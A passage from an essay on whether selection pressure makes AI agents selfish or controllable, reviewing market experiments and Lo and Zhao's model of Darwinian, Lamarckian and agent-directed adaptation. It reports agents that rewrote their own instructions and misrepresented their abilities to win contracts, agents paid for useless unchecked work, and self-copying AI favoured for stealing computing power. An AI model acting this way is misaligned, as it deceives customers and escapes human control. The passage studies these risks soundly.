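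This experiment gives Hendrycks some support. Competition produced agents that got paid for useless work, although no agent intended this and no one asked for it. But the experiment supports the domestication argument at least as much, because a market with a different payment rule turned the same starting agents into good calculators. The researchers set all the prices and controlled all the copying, which makes this a breeder scenario by Boudry's test. The agents also became useless rather than domineering. A customer who checked the answers would have stopped buying them, so the result applies mainly to work that customers can't or don't check.

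The token market does show a weakness in the domestication argument. A breeder who selects for one trait may get another with it, and a company trying to cut costs could lose accuracy or safety without meaning to. The researchers chose a link between traits that was already well known, but a real developer might not know which other traits will change.

Earlier experiments that Pilgrim and colleagues cite also had mixed results. In one, agents bidding for contracts rewrote their own instructions, came to misrepresent their abilities and won more work. In another, agents played a game of giving for ten generations, with the more successful half surviving each time. Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those based on GPT-4o. Natural selection therefore doesn't always favour selfishness among AI agents, and under the same rules its effect can depend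 on the underlying model.

### Three ways to adapt

The other recent test is mathematical. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares the speed of three ways a population can adjust when its environment changes. In the model, each individual chooses between two actions, only one of which works in any given generation. Those who choose the other leave no offspring. A family line that always makes the same choice will eventually die out, so the best strategy is for its members to split between the two actions. If the first action works 60% of the time, 60% of the line should choose it.

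Suppose the first action works with probability p, but only a share f of the line chooses it. The growth the line loses in each generation, compared with the best strategy, is on average

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

In the main example p jumps from 0.4 to 0.6, while nearly all the population still has f = 0.4. This costs them 0.081, which gives a line with the new best behaviour an advantage of about 8% per generation. But only one individual in 10,000 starts with that behaviour. The population can then adapt in three ways:

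1. **Darwinian:** behaviour stays fixed in each line, and the better line gradually takes over.
2. **Lamarckian:** each generation of the worse line also learns, closes 10% of the gap to the best behaviour and passes on what it learned.
3. **Agent-directed:** before learning, the worse line also tries out one or more variants of its behaviour, each of which closes a random part of the gap, up to half. An outside evaluator picks the best.

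Lo and Zhao simulated each mechanism 200,000 times and counted the generations until the population's loss of growth fell to a small fraction of its starting value.

| Mechanism | Generations to 1% of the loss | Generations to 0.1% of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 3.9 | 5.2 |

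The Darwinian figure is high because the better line starts out rare. At 8% a generation, it needs about 114 generations to reach half the population. Learning avoids this delay. If it closes 10% of the gap each generation, about a tenth of the gap remains after 22 generations. The loss varies roughly with the square of the gap, so about 1% of the loss remains.

This supports Müller and colleagues' claim that inherited learning and deliberate improvement can make AI evolve much faster than organisms. But the size of the advantage depends on the model's assumptions. Every variant in the model is an improvement, so searching can never make things worse, whereas real agents accept harmful updates. The Darwinian population has no mutation to supply new behaviour. The model also measures time in generations rather than days, and a generation that tests ten variants may take longer than one that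 tests none.

The result also supports Boudry and Friederich's prediction that an AI able to redesign itself would have little reason to leave its improvement to blind selection. As learning brings the two lines closer together, their growth rates converge and natural selection has less effect. On this point, fast evolution and loss of human control are separate dangers, because the fastest mechanism in the model also relies least on blind selection.

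Another of Lo and Zhao's results is more worrying for breeders. If the evaluator aims at the wrong behaviour, the agents approach it just as quickly as they would have approached the right one, and testing more variants only gets them there sooner. They keep improving by the evaluator's measure. For example, if the evaluator aims at 0.55 when the best value is 0.6, the agents get close to 0.55 within about ten generations and stay there. The line with the correct behaviour can still take over, but its advantage is now only 0.5% a generation, so it would take about 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population.

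In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the breeder's mistake, the opposite of its role in Hendrycks's argument. It can correct the mistake only because Lo and Zhao define the best behaviour as the one that makes a line grow fastest. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, stealing computing power might make a line grow fastest, and selection would then favour it.
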